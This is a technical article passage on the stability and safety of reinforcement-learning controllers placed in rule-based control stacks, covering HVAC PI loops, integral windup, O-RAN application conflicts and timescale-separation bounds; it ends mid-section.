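# Safety of learned reinforcement-learning controllers in rule-based control stacks

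## Control stacks and the places a learned policy can take in them

Industrial plants, large buildings and data centres usually run under a control stack, which is a set of controllers acting on one system. Some of these controllers set targets for others, and some only share the system's pipes, ducts or power supply. Engineers have traditionally written every controller in the stack by hand. Some engineers now replace one of them with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which software improves its choices by trying actions and measuring the results, and leave the rest of the stack as it was. The safety of this arrangement depends both on how well the learned controller does its own task and on how it interacts with the other controllers, which act on the same equipment and respond to what it does.

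In a chemical plant, an optimiser usually works out operating points, a planning controller with a model of the process turns them into targets, and simple regulators track those targets (Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024, *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*). The counterpart in large buildings is a "sequence of operations", a set of rules based on experience and basic physics that switches equipment on and off and sets each machine's targets (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*).

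### Feedback, rules and interlocks in a chilled-water loop

In a chilled-water loop, for example, a large refrigeration machine called a chiller cools water, and a pump sends the water to coils in the building. Fans blow room air across the coils, which warms the water before it returns to the chiller. A sensor measures the temperature of the water leaving the chiller, and a controller compares the reading with a target value called the setpoint. If the setpoint is 6.7 °C and the water is at 7.2 °C, the controller makes the chiller's compressor work harder. As the reading falls, the controller eases the compressor back. This cycle, in which the controller acts on a measurement and its action changes the next measurement, is called feedback.

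Most controllers of this kind in buildings are PI controllers (proportional-integral). Write e(t) for the error, here the measured temperature minus the setpoint. The controller's output is then

u(t) = Kₚ e(t) + Kᵢ ∫ e(t) dt

The first term responds to the present error and the second to the error accumulated over time; the constants Kₚ and Kᵢ are the controller's gains. With the first term alone, the controller can hold its output away from the resting value only while some error remains, so the system settles at an offset from its target. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) simulates a heated room after a 3 °C drop in outdoor temperature. With only the proportional term, and a combined gain of controller and room of 8, the room settled 0.33 °C off target, which is 3/(1 + 8). A higher gain shrinks the offset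 but brings the loop nearer to oscillation. The second term removes the offset because it keeps changing until the error is zero.

Accumulating the error can cause integral windup. When the actuator is at its limit or switched off, the error persists and the sum keeps growing. In a second simulation of the same room, Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues left the controller running through an eight-hour night shutdown. After the restart, it held the heating valve fully open, and the room temperature overshot by more than 6 °C. A standard remedy, which stops the sum from growing while the valve cannot follow the command, kept the overshoot below 0.5 °C.

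Threshold rules act in steps, such as starting a second chiller when the load rises above one value and stopping it when the load falls below a lower one. The gap between the two values prevents rapid switching when the load hovers near a threshold. An interlock is a rule that blocks or forces an action regardless of the other controllers' commands. Chillers commonly have one that shuts off the compressor when water stops flowing, because standing water could freeze and burst the tubes.

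An outer loop changes the setpoint, and the inner loop, a PI loop beneath it, tracks that setpoint. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando, 2026) modelled an office building in Brisbane where the outer loop chose a chilled-water setpoint between 5.5 and 11 °C every hour. The simplest rule would hold 6.67 °C all week. Warmer water makes the chiller about 3% more efficient per degree, but the coil then needs more water, and pump power grows with roughly the cube of the flow. Above about 8 °C, the pump reached full speed, the supply air could no longer stay cold enough, and the fan used more power. The chilled-water setpoint therefore affects the pump and the fan as well as the chiller.

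### What a reinforcement-learning policy is

A policy is a function, in current work usually a neural network, that turns an observation into an action. After each action the training program receives a reward, a number that scores the result, and adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. For Luo and colleagues, the observation was a set of 50 plant measurements such as temperatures, flow rates and on/off states, the action was a list of 12 values, and the reward was the negative of the energy the plant used over five minutes. Training data can come from a simulator or from logs. Zhao and colleagues trained in simulation, which took between 9 and 25 minutes on a laptop, and found that whenever the model allowed physically impossible cooling that used no energy, the policy quickly learned to use it. Luo and colleagues started from records of the plant under its existing controller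 and retrained every day on all the data so far; a month gave them about 10,000 examples. Once training stops, the policy is a feedback law like the PI formula above, except that its parameters come from training instead of from an engineer.

### Where the policy attaches

A policy that chooses setpoints sits in the outer loop. It reads many of the same sensors as the conventional loops and writes the targets they track, while the inner loops keep their gains and actuators. The policy that Luo and colleagues tested on two commercial cooling plants with the equipment maker Trane mainly chose setpoints. At each step it compared about 100,000 candidate actions, dropped those its model predicted would break a limit, and sent one of the rest to the building management system, the plant's central control software, whose own checks could still alter it. Robots use the same arrangement at far higher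 speed. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a robotic hand in which a planner built on learned models issues commands 10 times a second to a position controller that runs 1,000 times a second.

How much a learned policy can gain in this place depends on the existing rule. In the chilled-water case of Zhao and colleagues, the policy matched an hour-by-hour exhaustive search, but both used only 0.18% less energy than the fixed setpoint, which is smaller than the 0.6% difference between two simulations of the same model. With a cold-water storage tank to charge and discharge, a policy cut the weekly cost by 7.8%, compared with 6.3% for the best rule, but a second training run from a different random start cut it by only 4.0%.

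A policy can instead tune the gains of a PI controller. Technicians usually do this by hand, raising the proportional gain until the loop starts to oscillate and then roughly halving it. Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers*, automated the job on a two-tank rig in a Honeywell laboratory. Water drains out of an upper tank and a pump replaces it. A level controller turns the error in the water level into a desired flow, and a flow controller turns the error in the flow into a pump speed. The learning program read the level loop's recent errors and outputs and adjusted the level controller's gains, on a slower timescale than the loop itself. It did not adjust the flow controller or share any signal with it, but the new gains made the flow controller's target move more sharply or more gently.

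Two later works vary the scheme in simulation. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for the Tuning of PI Controllers* (2022), an agent trained on simple simulated processes also performed well on a simulated copy of the two-tank rig, which is nonlinear and slower than any process it trained on. Bloor and colleagues put the controller inside the policy, so that a neural network resets the gains as a chemical reactor moves between operating points. Gain tuning can also include protection against instability. In *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the program restores a baseline set of gains once a running performance measure passes a limit.

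A residual policy leaves the conventional controller's gains alone and adds a correction to its output. Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, used one on a robot arm that had to insert a block between two standing blocks without tipping them over. The command was

u = h(m) + π(m, o)

where h is the hand-designed controller, which reads only the robot's own state m, and π is the learned policy, which also reads the state o of the blocks. When the standing blocks started at varying angles the hand-designed controller failed, while the combination learned the task on the real robot in under three hours. The two parts share an input and, more importantly, the command itself. Johannink and colleagues point out that a well-designed h can make the robot's tracking error decay exponentially, but only if one neglects the learned term.

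It also matters where the correction is added to the conventional controller's output. In *SwingRL* (2026), which concerns loads hanging from a cable, the bounded correction is added to the conventional controller's velocity target before the saturation and smoothing stages, so the same limits apply to both. The policy also receives the command that the conventional controller would have executed alone. Smoothing matters because unsmoothed actions can excite the hardware. *Predict the Swing, Match the Speed* (2026), on a robot that guides a swinging pipe into place, lists this as a known pitfall of residual policies and reports that it arose in that project too. A residual policy also needs a more capable conventional controller than a setpoint policy does because, as *Physical AI* points out, a controller that only tracks targets need not be able to do the task by itself.

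When the policy drives an actuator directly, it replaces the PI controller, and conventional logic supervises it. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a simulated air-handling unit that works this way. Its reward depends only on how far the room temperature deviates from 22 °C, and a fixed rule overrides any action that would push carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million. The real cooling plants described by Luo and colleagues are a partial example, since some of the policy's actions switched machines on and off, again subject to checks in the building management system. The policy and the supervisor share the actuator command, and both need the measurement that the limit refers to. The override can hinder learning. According to Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, a constraint controller beneath the policy enforces the limits but gives too little feedback during training, so designers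 have also put penalties in the reward.

A policy may also act beside peer controllers, exchanging no targets with them but interacting with them through the plant. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe this interaction between conventional controllers for several heating circuits on one water supply: when one valve moves, the pressure in the other circuits changes, their valves move in response, and the group can keep oscillating without reaching a steady state. In their other example, an air handler and its rooms all regulate airflow. The loops interfere less when the air handler regulates duct pressure and only the rooms regulate airflow, because the two measurements have different dynamics. A learned chiller controller also has such peers. *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a plant in which learned agents set the chillers'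 temperatures while conventional controllers in the building use the water to meet the room setpoints. Colder water makes that task easier, so the agents affect those controllers whenever they change the water temperature, even though they write nothing to them.

### Stacks in which everything is learned

End-to-end learned control instead uses one policy to map measurements directly to actuator commands. This leaves no conventional controller for the policy to disturb, but the reward must then encode everything that the error signal used to. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the task into levels, but it learns the levels too, so training can fit them to one another.

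In a mixed stack, only the learned layer adapts. The PI gains, thresholds and interlock limits usually predate the policy, and they stay fixed during training. Luo and colleagues, for example, treat the building management system as part of the environment, and Lawrence and colleagues treat their flow controller the same way. One advantage of the conventional layers is that their formulas are known, so an engineer can calculate how they will respond to a given change in the learned layer's output.

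### Stability, bounded deviation and safety

A loop is stable if the system returns to its resting point after a passing disturbance. *MAD* (Furieri, Shenoy and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal definition that also covers nonlinear systems. The closed loop is stable if every sequence of disturbances w with a finite p-norm produces a sequence of states x and a sequence of control inputs u that also have finite p-norms. The p-norm of a sequence is the p-th root of the sum, over all time steps, of its magnitude raised to the power p. Finite gain is a stronger property. It requires the p-norm of the response to be at most a constant γ times that of the disturbance.

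Bounded deviation means that the controlled variable stays within a fixed distance of its setpoint for a stated range of disturbances. Safety, in the narrow control-theory sense, means that the system never leaves an allowed set of states. Suppose the water in a chilled-water loop must stay within 2 °C of its setpoint, and the allowed set contains every state in which the water is at 4 °C or above. Three invented cases show that a loop can have any one of the properties without the other two.

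- **Stable only.** The setpoint is 6.5 °C, and half of the building's coils close at once at the end of the working day. The chiller is briefly too strong for the load, the water falls to 3.5 °C, and the PI controller then brings it back to 6.5 °C. The disturbance died away, but the water went 3 °C off target and below the limit.
- **Bounded only.** An on/off rule holds a setpoint of 5 °C, and the water swings between 3.7 and 6.3 °C for as long as the chiller runs. It never strays more than 2 °C. The swing never dies away either, and a cycle that lasts for ever has an infinite p-norm however small it is. On every cycle the water drops below 4 °C.
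- **Safe only.** The setpoint is 9 °C and the PI controller's gain is far too high, so the compressor runs back and forth between minimum and full output and the water between 5 and 13 °C. No state leaves the allowed set, yet the loop never settles and the deviation is twice the bound.

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not guarantee any of these by itself. It maximises an expected sum of rewards, and a rare excursion may lower that sum only slightly. Furieri and colleagues note that standard policies are not guaranteed in advance to be stable, and that a randomly initialised one may produce an unstable closed loop, which can disrupt training. Luo and colleagues kept 24 limits on plant measurements out of the reward and discarded actions that their model predicted would break one. This method keeps the plant within the limits only as long as the predictions are correct.

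## How a learned layer disturbs the controllers around it

A learned policy can disturb the controllers around it in two ways. In a one-way disturbance, the policy changes its output in response to things the other controllers do not affect, such as the weather, the hour or the price of electricity. The other controllers must adjust to each change, but their adjustments do not cause another, so the disturbance dies away once the policy's output stops changing. In a feedback interaction, the policy responds to a measurement that the other controllers' adjustments affect. Each adjustment then causes the policy to change its output again, and these changes can grow without any outside cause.

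Whether the disturbance grows depends on two numbers, g and k. Suppose the plant settles between moves, a setpoint move of one unit changes the policy's measurement by g units, and the policy responds to a one-unit change in that measurement by moving the setpoint −k units. If the disturbance is one-way, k is zero. Otherwise, each round multiplies the disturbance by −gk. If gk is 0.5, about 3% of the disturbance remains after five rounds. If gk is 1.2, the disturbance grows to about two and a half times its original size in five rounds, and because it changes sign each round, the plant oscillates more and more widely.

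### Disturbances that end when the policy stops moving

Each time the policy changes a setpoint, the inner loop has a new error to remove. For example, in a chilled-water loop where the error shrinks to 37% of its size every five minutes, a 2 °C step that the policy then holds leaves an error of 0.7 °C after five minutes and 0.1 °C after fifteen. If the policy instead switches the setpoint between 7 and 9 °C every five minutes, the water swings between about 7.5 and 8.5 °C and never reaches either setpoint. With a PI controller whose proportional gain is 10 percentage points of compressor output per degree, each switch also shifts the compressor command by 20 points at once.

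*A Comparison of Classical and Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for HVAC Control* (2023) describes a policy that works as a supervisor, supplying heating and cooling setpoints to a conventional controller. Any such policy makes extra work for the controller, which must track each changed setpoint. This can also create a feedback loop. If the policy takes the compressor's power as an input, it may reverse a setpoint change because of the power peak that the change caused, then repeat the change when the power falls.

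A setpoint that the actuator cannot reach quickly causes integral windup, because the controller keeps adding up the error while the actuator is stuck at its limit. The sum falls only once the error changes sign, so the process overshoots the setpoint.

Suppose a heater at full power warms a room by 2 °C an hour, and holds it at 18 °C with 30% of its output. The controller adds 20 percentage points of output per degree of error, and another 20 points for each degree of error that lasts an hour. The policy raises the setpoint from 18 to 23 °C in one step:

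- The proportional term alone adds 100 points, so the heater goes straight to its limit.
- The room needs two and a half hours to reach 23 °C, and in that time the accumulated error adds 125 points to the command.
- At 23 °C the error is zero, but the command stands at 155%, so the heater stays at full power.
- The command drops below 100% only 56 minutes later, when the room is at almost 25 °C.

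If the controller had stopped adding up the error while the heater was at its limit, the heater would have started to reduce its output at 19.5 °C. A setpoint step has the same effect as the night shutdown that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues simulated, except that with the step the actuator is at its limit instead of switched off.

Not every published controller shows protection against windup. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning in buildings, gives the formula of a PI controller that opens a zone's air damper when the zone is too warm. The formula limits the damper opening but not the integral. If a policy made the supply air too warm to cool the zone even through a fully open damper, the integral would keep growing under this formula. The policy and the controller can also disturb each other. If the policy responds to the shortfall by moving the setpoint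 further still, the error grows while the actuator is already at its limit, and windup gets worse.

Threshold rules respond to the size of a setpoint step as well as to the final setpoint. Consider a backup heater that starts when the setpoint exceeds the room temperature by more than 1.5 °C. The room is at 20 °C, and the policy raises the setpoint from 20 °C to 22 °C. A single step starts the heater, but two steps of 1 °C do not if the room warms by at least 0.5 °C between them. If the main heating warms the room by 0.5 °C an hour, the steps must be at least an hour apart.

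The house in *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) has a heat pump rated at 4.5 kW and 19 kW of backup heaters that start in stages, so its heating demand could rise about fivefold if all the backup heaters ran. *Learning Agent for a Heat-Pump Thermostat With a Set-Back Strategy* (2015) treats avoiding backup heat as a main challenge for a learned thermostat. In that paper, an auxiliary heater starts when the indoor temperature reaches a preset threshold. Two example agents let a house cool between 7:00 and 17:00. One reheated it in time with the heat pump alone, and the other set off the auxiliary heater. The right time to start reheating depended on the building. In one example heating could wait until 17:00, while in another it had to begin at about 15:00.

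A policy can also trigger a rule in a part of the building it was not trying to change. In the *Building2Building* stack, one central setpoint fixes the temperature of the air supplied to many zones, and each zone has a small heating coil that starts when the zone falls below its heating setpoint. If a policy lowers the central setpoint to cool a sunny room, a shaded room may become too cold even with its damper at the minimum. Its coil then heats air that the plant has just cooled. This waste continues until the policy raises the setpoint again, but it does not grow.

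### Interactions that can grow by themselves

Two controllers that are each stable alone can be unstable together when they correct the same error at a similar speed. Suppose a room is 1 °C too warm, and every ten minutes a valve controller adds enough cooling to lower the temperature by 1.1 times the error. Alone, it overshoots and leaves the room 0.1 °C too cold, then 0.01 °C too warm. If a learned policy reads the same temperature every ten minutes and makes an equal correction by changing the water temperature, the two together remove 2.2 times the error. The room then goes from 1 °C too warm to 1.2 °C too cold, then to 1.4 °C too warm and 1.7 °C too cold.

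The oscillation disappears if the policy acts once an hour. After each joint correction, the valve controller then acts five times alone and removes practically all of the error before the policy acts again. This is the idea behind timescale separation, a gap in speed large enough that the fast loop nearly settles before the slow one moves much.

Two controllers that both accumulate error can also work against each other without oscillating. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe neighbouring air boxes that supply one common space, each with its own temperature sensor, under the condition that both sensors read the same value. If one sensor reads 0.5 °C higher than the other, no room temperature makes both errors zero. One box keeps opening and the other keeps closing until one reaches its limit, and then its integral winds up. A policy that adjusts a setpoint in small increments accumulates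 error in much the same way, so it can gradually work against a PI controller whose sensor reads differently from its own.

In the remaining case, the policy moves the plant to an operating point where another loop's fixed tuning no longer fits. A heating coil, for example, delivers heat in proportion to the water flow times the water's temperature drop across the coil. Suppose the water leaves the coil at 30 °C, and an engineer tuned the valve controller with water entering at 40 °C, so that each correction removed 0.8 of the error. If the policy raises the entering water to 60 °C, the drop grows from 10 to 30 °C, and the same valve movement delivers three times as much heat. Each correction now changes the air temperature by 2.4 times the error, so air that is 1 °C too cold becomes 1.4 °C too warm and then about 2 °C too cold. The swings grow until the valve reaches its limits.

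Here the oscillation grows inside the valve's own loop, and the policy may have moved only once. An operator can't stop it by freezing the policy's output, because that only breaks the loop between the policy and the valve controller. The oscillation continues until the water temperature comes back down or someone retunes the valve controller. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list the change of gain with load among the factors that decide whether a building's controls are stable, along with sampling period and interaction between loops, but they do not measure the effect of the gain change.

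### Two controllers that write to the same or coupled variables

Suppose a policy sets a pump to 80% speed every ten seconds, and a conventional rule sets it to 60% five seconds after each of those commands. If the pump follows the latest command, it changes speed every five seconds and averages 70%, a speed that neither controller commanded. Controllers can also conflict when they set different variables but share a resource. For example, if two machines may each draw up to 60 kW from a 100 kW supply, they can overload it while staying within their own limits.

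Mobile networks provide the best-documented cases. The radio access network is the part of a mobile network that connects phones to base stations. In an open radio access network (O-RAN), operators can run control applications from several vendors side by side. The faster ones, called xApps, usually act every 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and the slower ones, called rApps, at intervals above 1 second.

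The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the specifications, divides conflicts between applications into direct, indirect and implicit ones. A direct conflict arises when applications set the same parameter. In indirect and implicit conflicts, applications set different parameters but still affect each other. Papers distinguish these two types differently. In *PACIFISTA*, Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) call such a conflict indirect if the dependency is observable and implicit if it is not. In *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler*, Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025) call it indirect if both applications target the same performance measure and implicit if they target different ones. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) describes the official distinction as hard to understand.

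*Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested a direct conflict between two hand-written applications, using real radio transmission between one base station and three phones. The network's radio capacity was divided into two slices, A for priority phones and B for the rest. Each application recalculated the slices' quotas every ten seconds. One set slice A's quota to the average of one half and the fraction of connected phones that belonged to slice A. The other always gave each slice half the capacity.

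With one phone on each slice, both rules gave slice A half, and throughput was steady. When a second phone joined slice A, the priority rule raised that slice's share to 58%, the average of 2/3 and 1/2, while the equal split kept it at 50%. Throughput then began to fluctuate on all the phones. In one run, the phone on slice B swung between about 10 and 24 megabits per second (the paper's text uses megabytes, but its table uses megabits). Over ten runs, the standard deviation of throughput averaged 2.96 megabits per second. In ten more runs, the network's controller rejected the equal-split commands whenever the two applications conflicted. The standard deviation fell to 0.65 megabits per second, and mean throughput rose from 14.2 to 15.1.

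Neither application responded to the throughput changes that the other caused, because the two formulas use only the numbers of phones and slices. The oscillation could therefore last but not grow. In that one run, throughput still swung more than the quotas suggest. Slice B's quota alternated between 42% and 50%, while its phone's throughput more than doubled.

Brach del Prever and colleagues also used applications that could not respond to each other, on a network emulator with six phones. A throughput application and an energy-saving application each drew a new allocation at random from a fixed distribution every 250 milliseconds. Running them together made the allocation oscillate, with larger oscillations when the two distributions were further apart. Throughput was about 50% lower than with the throughput application alone according to the paper's introduction, but up to 30% lower according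 to its abstract. Three applications trained by reinforcement learning towards a shared goal conflicted much less, but the researchers recorded each one's behaviour separately and then compared the recordings, which cannot reveal feedback between the applications.

A follow-up by the same group, *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2026), provides an indirect test for such feedback. They predicted the outcome of a direct conflict from recordings of each application running alone. They assumed that the latest command always applies, and weighted each application's recorded behaviour by how often it sends a command. If one sends a command every 2 seconds and the other every 10, the weights are 5/6 and 1/6. The prediction can be exact only if each application decides as it would alone, that is, if the disturbance is one-way.

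Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues then ran an energy-saving and a throughput application together and measured the largest gap between the predicted and observed cumulative distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was at most 0.17 for throughput but reached 0.45 for the allocation when the energy-saving application wrote more often. They explain that this application moves in small steps and always leaves enough capacity for current requests, so the allocation seldom fell as low as predicted. They also warn that the method may become less accurate when applications respond strongly to one another.

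Learned policies can conflict even when they set different parameters. Cinemre and colleagues simulated four radio units and 16 users. One policy chose the transmission power for each block of radio capacity, and the other assigned the blocks to users. Each had trained for 100,000 episodes with the other resource split equally. When the two ran together, performance dropped by 5% with light traffic and slow-moving users, and by 16% with heavy traffic and fast-moving ones. Cinemre and colleagues suggest that the power policy may allocate power to blocks that have no user, or give little power to a user with many blocks. Each policy observed quantities that the other changed, so a feedback path existed, but average performance does not show whether the pair oscillated.

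Zhang, Zhou and Erol-Kantarci (2022) simulated a similar pair earlier in *Team Learning-Based Resource Allocation for Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN)*, but let the policies exchange their intended actions before acting. Under heavy traffic, throughput was about 8% higher than with independent policies, and the share of dropped packets was 64.8% lower. Much of the loss with independent policies therefore came from neither policy knowing the other's next action.

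Other work describes the same effects without measuring them in as much detail. *ZODIAC* (2026) reports that handovers, the transfers of phones between base stations, oscillate when a load-balancing application and an energy-saving application control the same handover settings. In *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026), He, Luo and colleagues expect such conflicts, if unresolved, to cause oscillation across decision cycles, and the oscillation to worsen when each controller adapts to the others.

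### The same mechanisms with hand-written supervisors

None of the six mechanisms requires learning. A fixed schedule that raises the heating setpoint by 5 °C at six in the morning can cause windup and start a backup heater. The conventional stack in *Building2Building* includes a rule that adjusts the central air-temperature setpoint based on the zones' total demand for cooling. That demand depends on the setpoint, so the rule forms a feedback loop with the dampers. The applications that Sultana and colleagues tested were also hand-written.

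In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) ran hand-written applications at two levels, one setting quotas for three slices and the other guaranteeing capacity to individual phones. In 17 minutes with five phones, their detector logged 147 guarantees above the slice's quota and 49 cases in which the guarantees together exceeded the whole cell's capacity. The settings made both conflicts certain, because three phones each had a 40% guarantee, for a total of 120%, and no slice's quota could exceed 39%. Sinha and colleagues counted only conflicting commands and did not measure the effect on the phones' service. The detector also logged 11 episodes of repeated quota changes, but variable traffic could have caused those without any conflict.

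An engineer can find a feedback path in a hand-written rule and remove it. The quota application in this test reduces a slice's quota by a quarter when the slice uses less than half of it. Sinha and colleagues deliberately compared usage with the original quota, not the current one. If a slice has a quota of 33% of the cell and steadily uses 15%, it uses 45% of its quota, so the application reduces the quota to 24.75%. If the application compared usage with the reduced quota, the same usage would be 61%, so it would restore the original quota, reduce it again in the next cycle, and keep switching even though the traffic never changed. A neural network that observes usage as a share of the current quota could learn the same behaviour, and an engineer could not find it in any single line of code.

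## Timescale separation and the bounds it gives

In the earlier example of two controllers correcting one room temperature, the oscillation disappeared once the policy acted hourly. Singular perturbation theory formalizes this timescale separation. It splits a control stack into two simpler systems, one fast and one slow, and gives conditions under which the stack is stable if both systems are.

### The slow part, the fast part and the equilibrium map

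Let x be the slow state, for example the setpoint that a learned layer moves. Let z be the fast state, for example the water temperature and the accumulated error in the PI controller below. The standard model is

dx/dt = f(x, z)

ε dz/dt = g(x, z)

where f and g describe how the two parts change and ε is a small positive number. Halving ε doubles the speed of the fast part. In a control stack, ε is roughly the time the inner loop needs to settle divided by the time over which the learned layer moves its output appreciably.

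The equilibrium map φ gives the value at which the fast part settles for each fixed x, so g(x, φ(x)) = 0. In a chilled-water loop under a PI controller, the water temperature settles at the setpoint. The compressor output settles at the value the load and setpoint require, so a colder setpoint gives a higher output.

The theory then studies two systems in place of the original one:

- **The reduced system** treats the fast part as already settled: dx/dt = f(x, φ(x)). It describes what the learned layer would do if every setpoint took effect at once.
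- **The boundary-layer system** freezes the slow part. With y = z − φ(x) for the distance from equilibrium and θ = t/ε for a stretched clock, it is dy/dθ = g(x, φ(x) + y). It describes the inner loop under a constant setpoint.

Each system corresponds to work that engineers often do anyway. They usually tune an inner loop at a constant setpoint, and when they train the policy in a simulator where the inner loops settle instantly, they are training it on the reduced system.

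### The classical result

The theory goes back to Ludwig Prandtl's 1904 paper on the thin layers of fluid next to a solid surface. Andrey Tikhonov proved the central theorem in 1948, and control engineers took it up in the late 1960s. As Lobry, Sari and Touhami (1998) state the theorem, suppose that the reduced system has a solution x₀(t) from time 0 to time T. Then, as ε approaches zero,

x(t) → x₀(t) for 0 ≤ t ≤ T

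z(t) → φ(x₀(t)) for 0 < t ≤ T

The second line leaves out t = 0 because the fast part can start anywhere and needs a short time to reach its equilibrium. The main condition is that this equilibrium is stable for every frozen x, uniformly in x. The uniformity rules out an inner loop that settles more and more slowly towards one end of its range. The version in *Singular-Perturbations-Based Analysis of Dynamic Consensus in Directed Networks of Heterogeneous Nonlinear Systems* (2022) also requires f, g and their first derivatives to be continuous. Since the policy is part of f, this excludes a policy whose output jumps.

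Tikhonov's theorem covers only a finite period, so it does not establish stability, which also requires the reduced system to be stable. Corless and Glielmo (1991), in *Exponential Stability of Singularly Perturbed Systems*, showed that if both simpler systems are exponentially stable, so is the full system when ε is small enough. The full system's rate of convergence approaches that of the reduced system as ε approaches zero. For digital controllers, which act in steps, *Singular Perturbation Theory for a Finite-Dimensional, Discrete-Time Chi Nonlinear System* (2019) quotes a similar theorem. If the small parameter is below some threshold, the gap between the slow state and the reduced solution is at most proportional to the parameter at every step.

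Timescale separation cannot stabilize an unstable reduced system. In the earlier example with gk = 1.2, the plant settles completely between moves, yet the disturbance grows whether the policy acts every ten minutes or once a day. Smaller setpoint moves do help. If the layer moves the setpoint only halfway to the policy's proposed value, each round multiplies the disturbance by −0.1 instead of −1.2, and the disturbance dies away.

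These theorems also share a practical weakness, which is that they prove that a small enough ε exists without giving its value.

### The limit for a layer that integrates the error

In simple cases an engineer can calculate the limit directly. Take an inner loop made of two identical lags, each of which closes about 63% of the gap to its input in a time τ. The setpoint r drives the first lag, whose output v drives the second, whose output y is the measured value:

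τ dv/dt = r − v

τ dy/dt = v − y

Engineers abbreviate this loop as 1/(τp + 1)², where p stands for differentiation with respect to time. Above it sits a layer that integrates the error, moving the setpoint at K times the present error. If the target is zero, then

dr/dt = −K y

A learned policy that adjusts the setpoint in small increments behaves in much the same way.

Both simpler systems are stable for every positive K and τ. With the setpoint frozen, the two lags settle at y = r. With the lags settled, the setpoint follows dr/dt = −K r and decays to zero. The full system, however, has a limit. Its solutions are combinations of terms exp(λt), where λ satisfies

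λ(τλ + 1)² + K = 0

The loop is stable when all three values of λ have negative real parts. They do for small K, and they move continuously as K grows, so instability can begin only where some λ equals iω, a steady oscillation at frequency ω. Substituting iω and separating the real and imaginary parts gives

K − 2τω² = 0

ω − τ²ω³ = 0

The second equation gives ω = 1/τ, and the first then gives K = 2/τ. The loop is therefore stable exactly when Kτ is below 2.

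At this frequency, each of the two lags delays the signal by an eighth of a cycle and divides its size by √2. The integrating layer delays it by another quarter of a cycle and multiplies its size by Kτ. The total delay around the loop is half a cycle, so the correction arrives when the error has changed sign and adds to it. Each trip around the loop also multiplies the oscillation's size by Kτ/2, so the oscillation grows when Kτ is above 2.

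If τ is 60 seconds, the limit on K is 1/30 per second, so an error of 1 °C must move the setpoint by less than 2 °C a minute. At the limit, the loop oscillates with a period of just over six minutes.

A sensible design keeps Kτ well below the limit. Kτ serves as ε here because it compares the speed of the lags with that of the layer. At Kτ = 0.01, the slowest part of the error decays about 2% faster than the reduced system predicts. At 0.1 it decays about 33% faster, so the approximation is already rough. Above 4/27, or about 0.15, the loop begins to oscillate on its way to the target. At Kτ = 1, half the limit, each swing is 36% as large as the one a full cycle earlier.

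### A bound that assumes nothing about the policy

To apply the limit on Kτ, an engineer must know how the layer responds to errors, which is hard to establish for a neural network. A different bound uses only a cap on the layer's output. Suppose the layer changes the setpoint by at most s at each step and then holds it for at least a time h, and the inner loop is a single lag with time constant τ. During each hold, the tracking error then shrinks to at most q = exp(−h/τ) times its starting value.

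If E is the largest possible error just after one step, the error falls to at most qE before the next step, which adds at most s. The new maximum is qE + s. Starting from a settled loop and repeating the argument gives s(1 + q + q² + …), and this sum stays below

s / (1 − exp(−h/τ))

The same method works for the loop with two lags. A time t after a step of size s, that step still contributes (1 + t/τ) exp(−t/τ) times s to the error, and adding up the contributions of all earlier steps gives the worst case. With τ = 60 seconds the bounds are:

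| Shortest hold h | Error bound, one lag | Error bound, two lags |
|---|---|---|
| 300 seconds | 1.01s | 1.04s |
| 60 seconds | 1.58s | 2.50s |
| 30 seconds | 2.54s | 4.50s |
| 1 second | 60.5s | 120.5s |

A hold of five time constants keeps the error to little more than one step. The cap on each step provides little protection when the hold is one second, because the layer can then take sixty steps while the loop is still responding to the first.

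An engineer can also start from the largest acceptable error E and solve for the hold time, h = −τ ln(1 − s/E). In the single-lag loop, for steps of 0.5 °C and an error of at most 1 °C, the layer must hold each setpoint for about 42 seconds.

The error is largest when the policy always moves the setpoint in the same direction. In the earlier chilled-water example, where τ is five minutes and the policy switches between 7 and 9 °C every five minutes, the error just after each switch is about 1.5 °C. Steps of 2 °C in one direction at the same interval could bring it to almost 3.2 °C. A limited setpoint range prevents a long run of such steps. If the setpoint may move only between 7 and 9 °C and the water starts within that range, the error in the single-lag loop can never exceed 2 °C.

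The bound holds for any policy, including one that has never been trained or that responds to a broken sensor. But the inner loop must stay linear. Integral windup breaks this condition, and so does a change of operating point that alters the loop's gain, as in the earlier heating coil example. Outside disturbances add further error.

The bound's main weakness is that it limits only the distance between the measurement and the setpoint. A policy can keep the setpoint oscillating indefinitely without exceeding the bound. It can also choose a setpoint that is wrong for the building, and the inner loop will track it accurately.

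### An explicit bound for controllers that act in steps

If an engineer does know something about how the layer responds, a bound can cover stability as well. Carnevale, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Through the Lens of Operator Theory*, derive one for digital controllers. They point out that most earlier discrete-time results either prove only that a suitable value exists or give conservative bounds that are difficult to check. Their model is

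x⁺ = x + δ S(x, z)

z⁺ = F(x, z)

where the plus sign marks the value at the next step, S is the move that the slow layer proposes, and F is one step of the inner loop. The factor δ scales down every proposed move. The setpoint that moved half of the way to the policy's proposal is an example with δ = 0.5.

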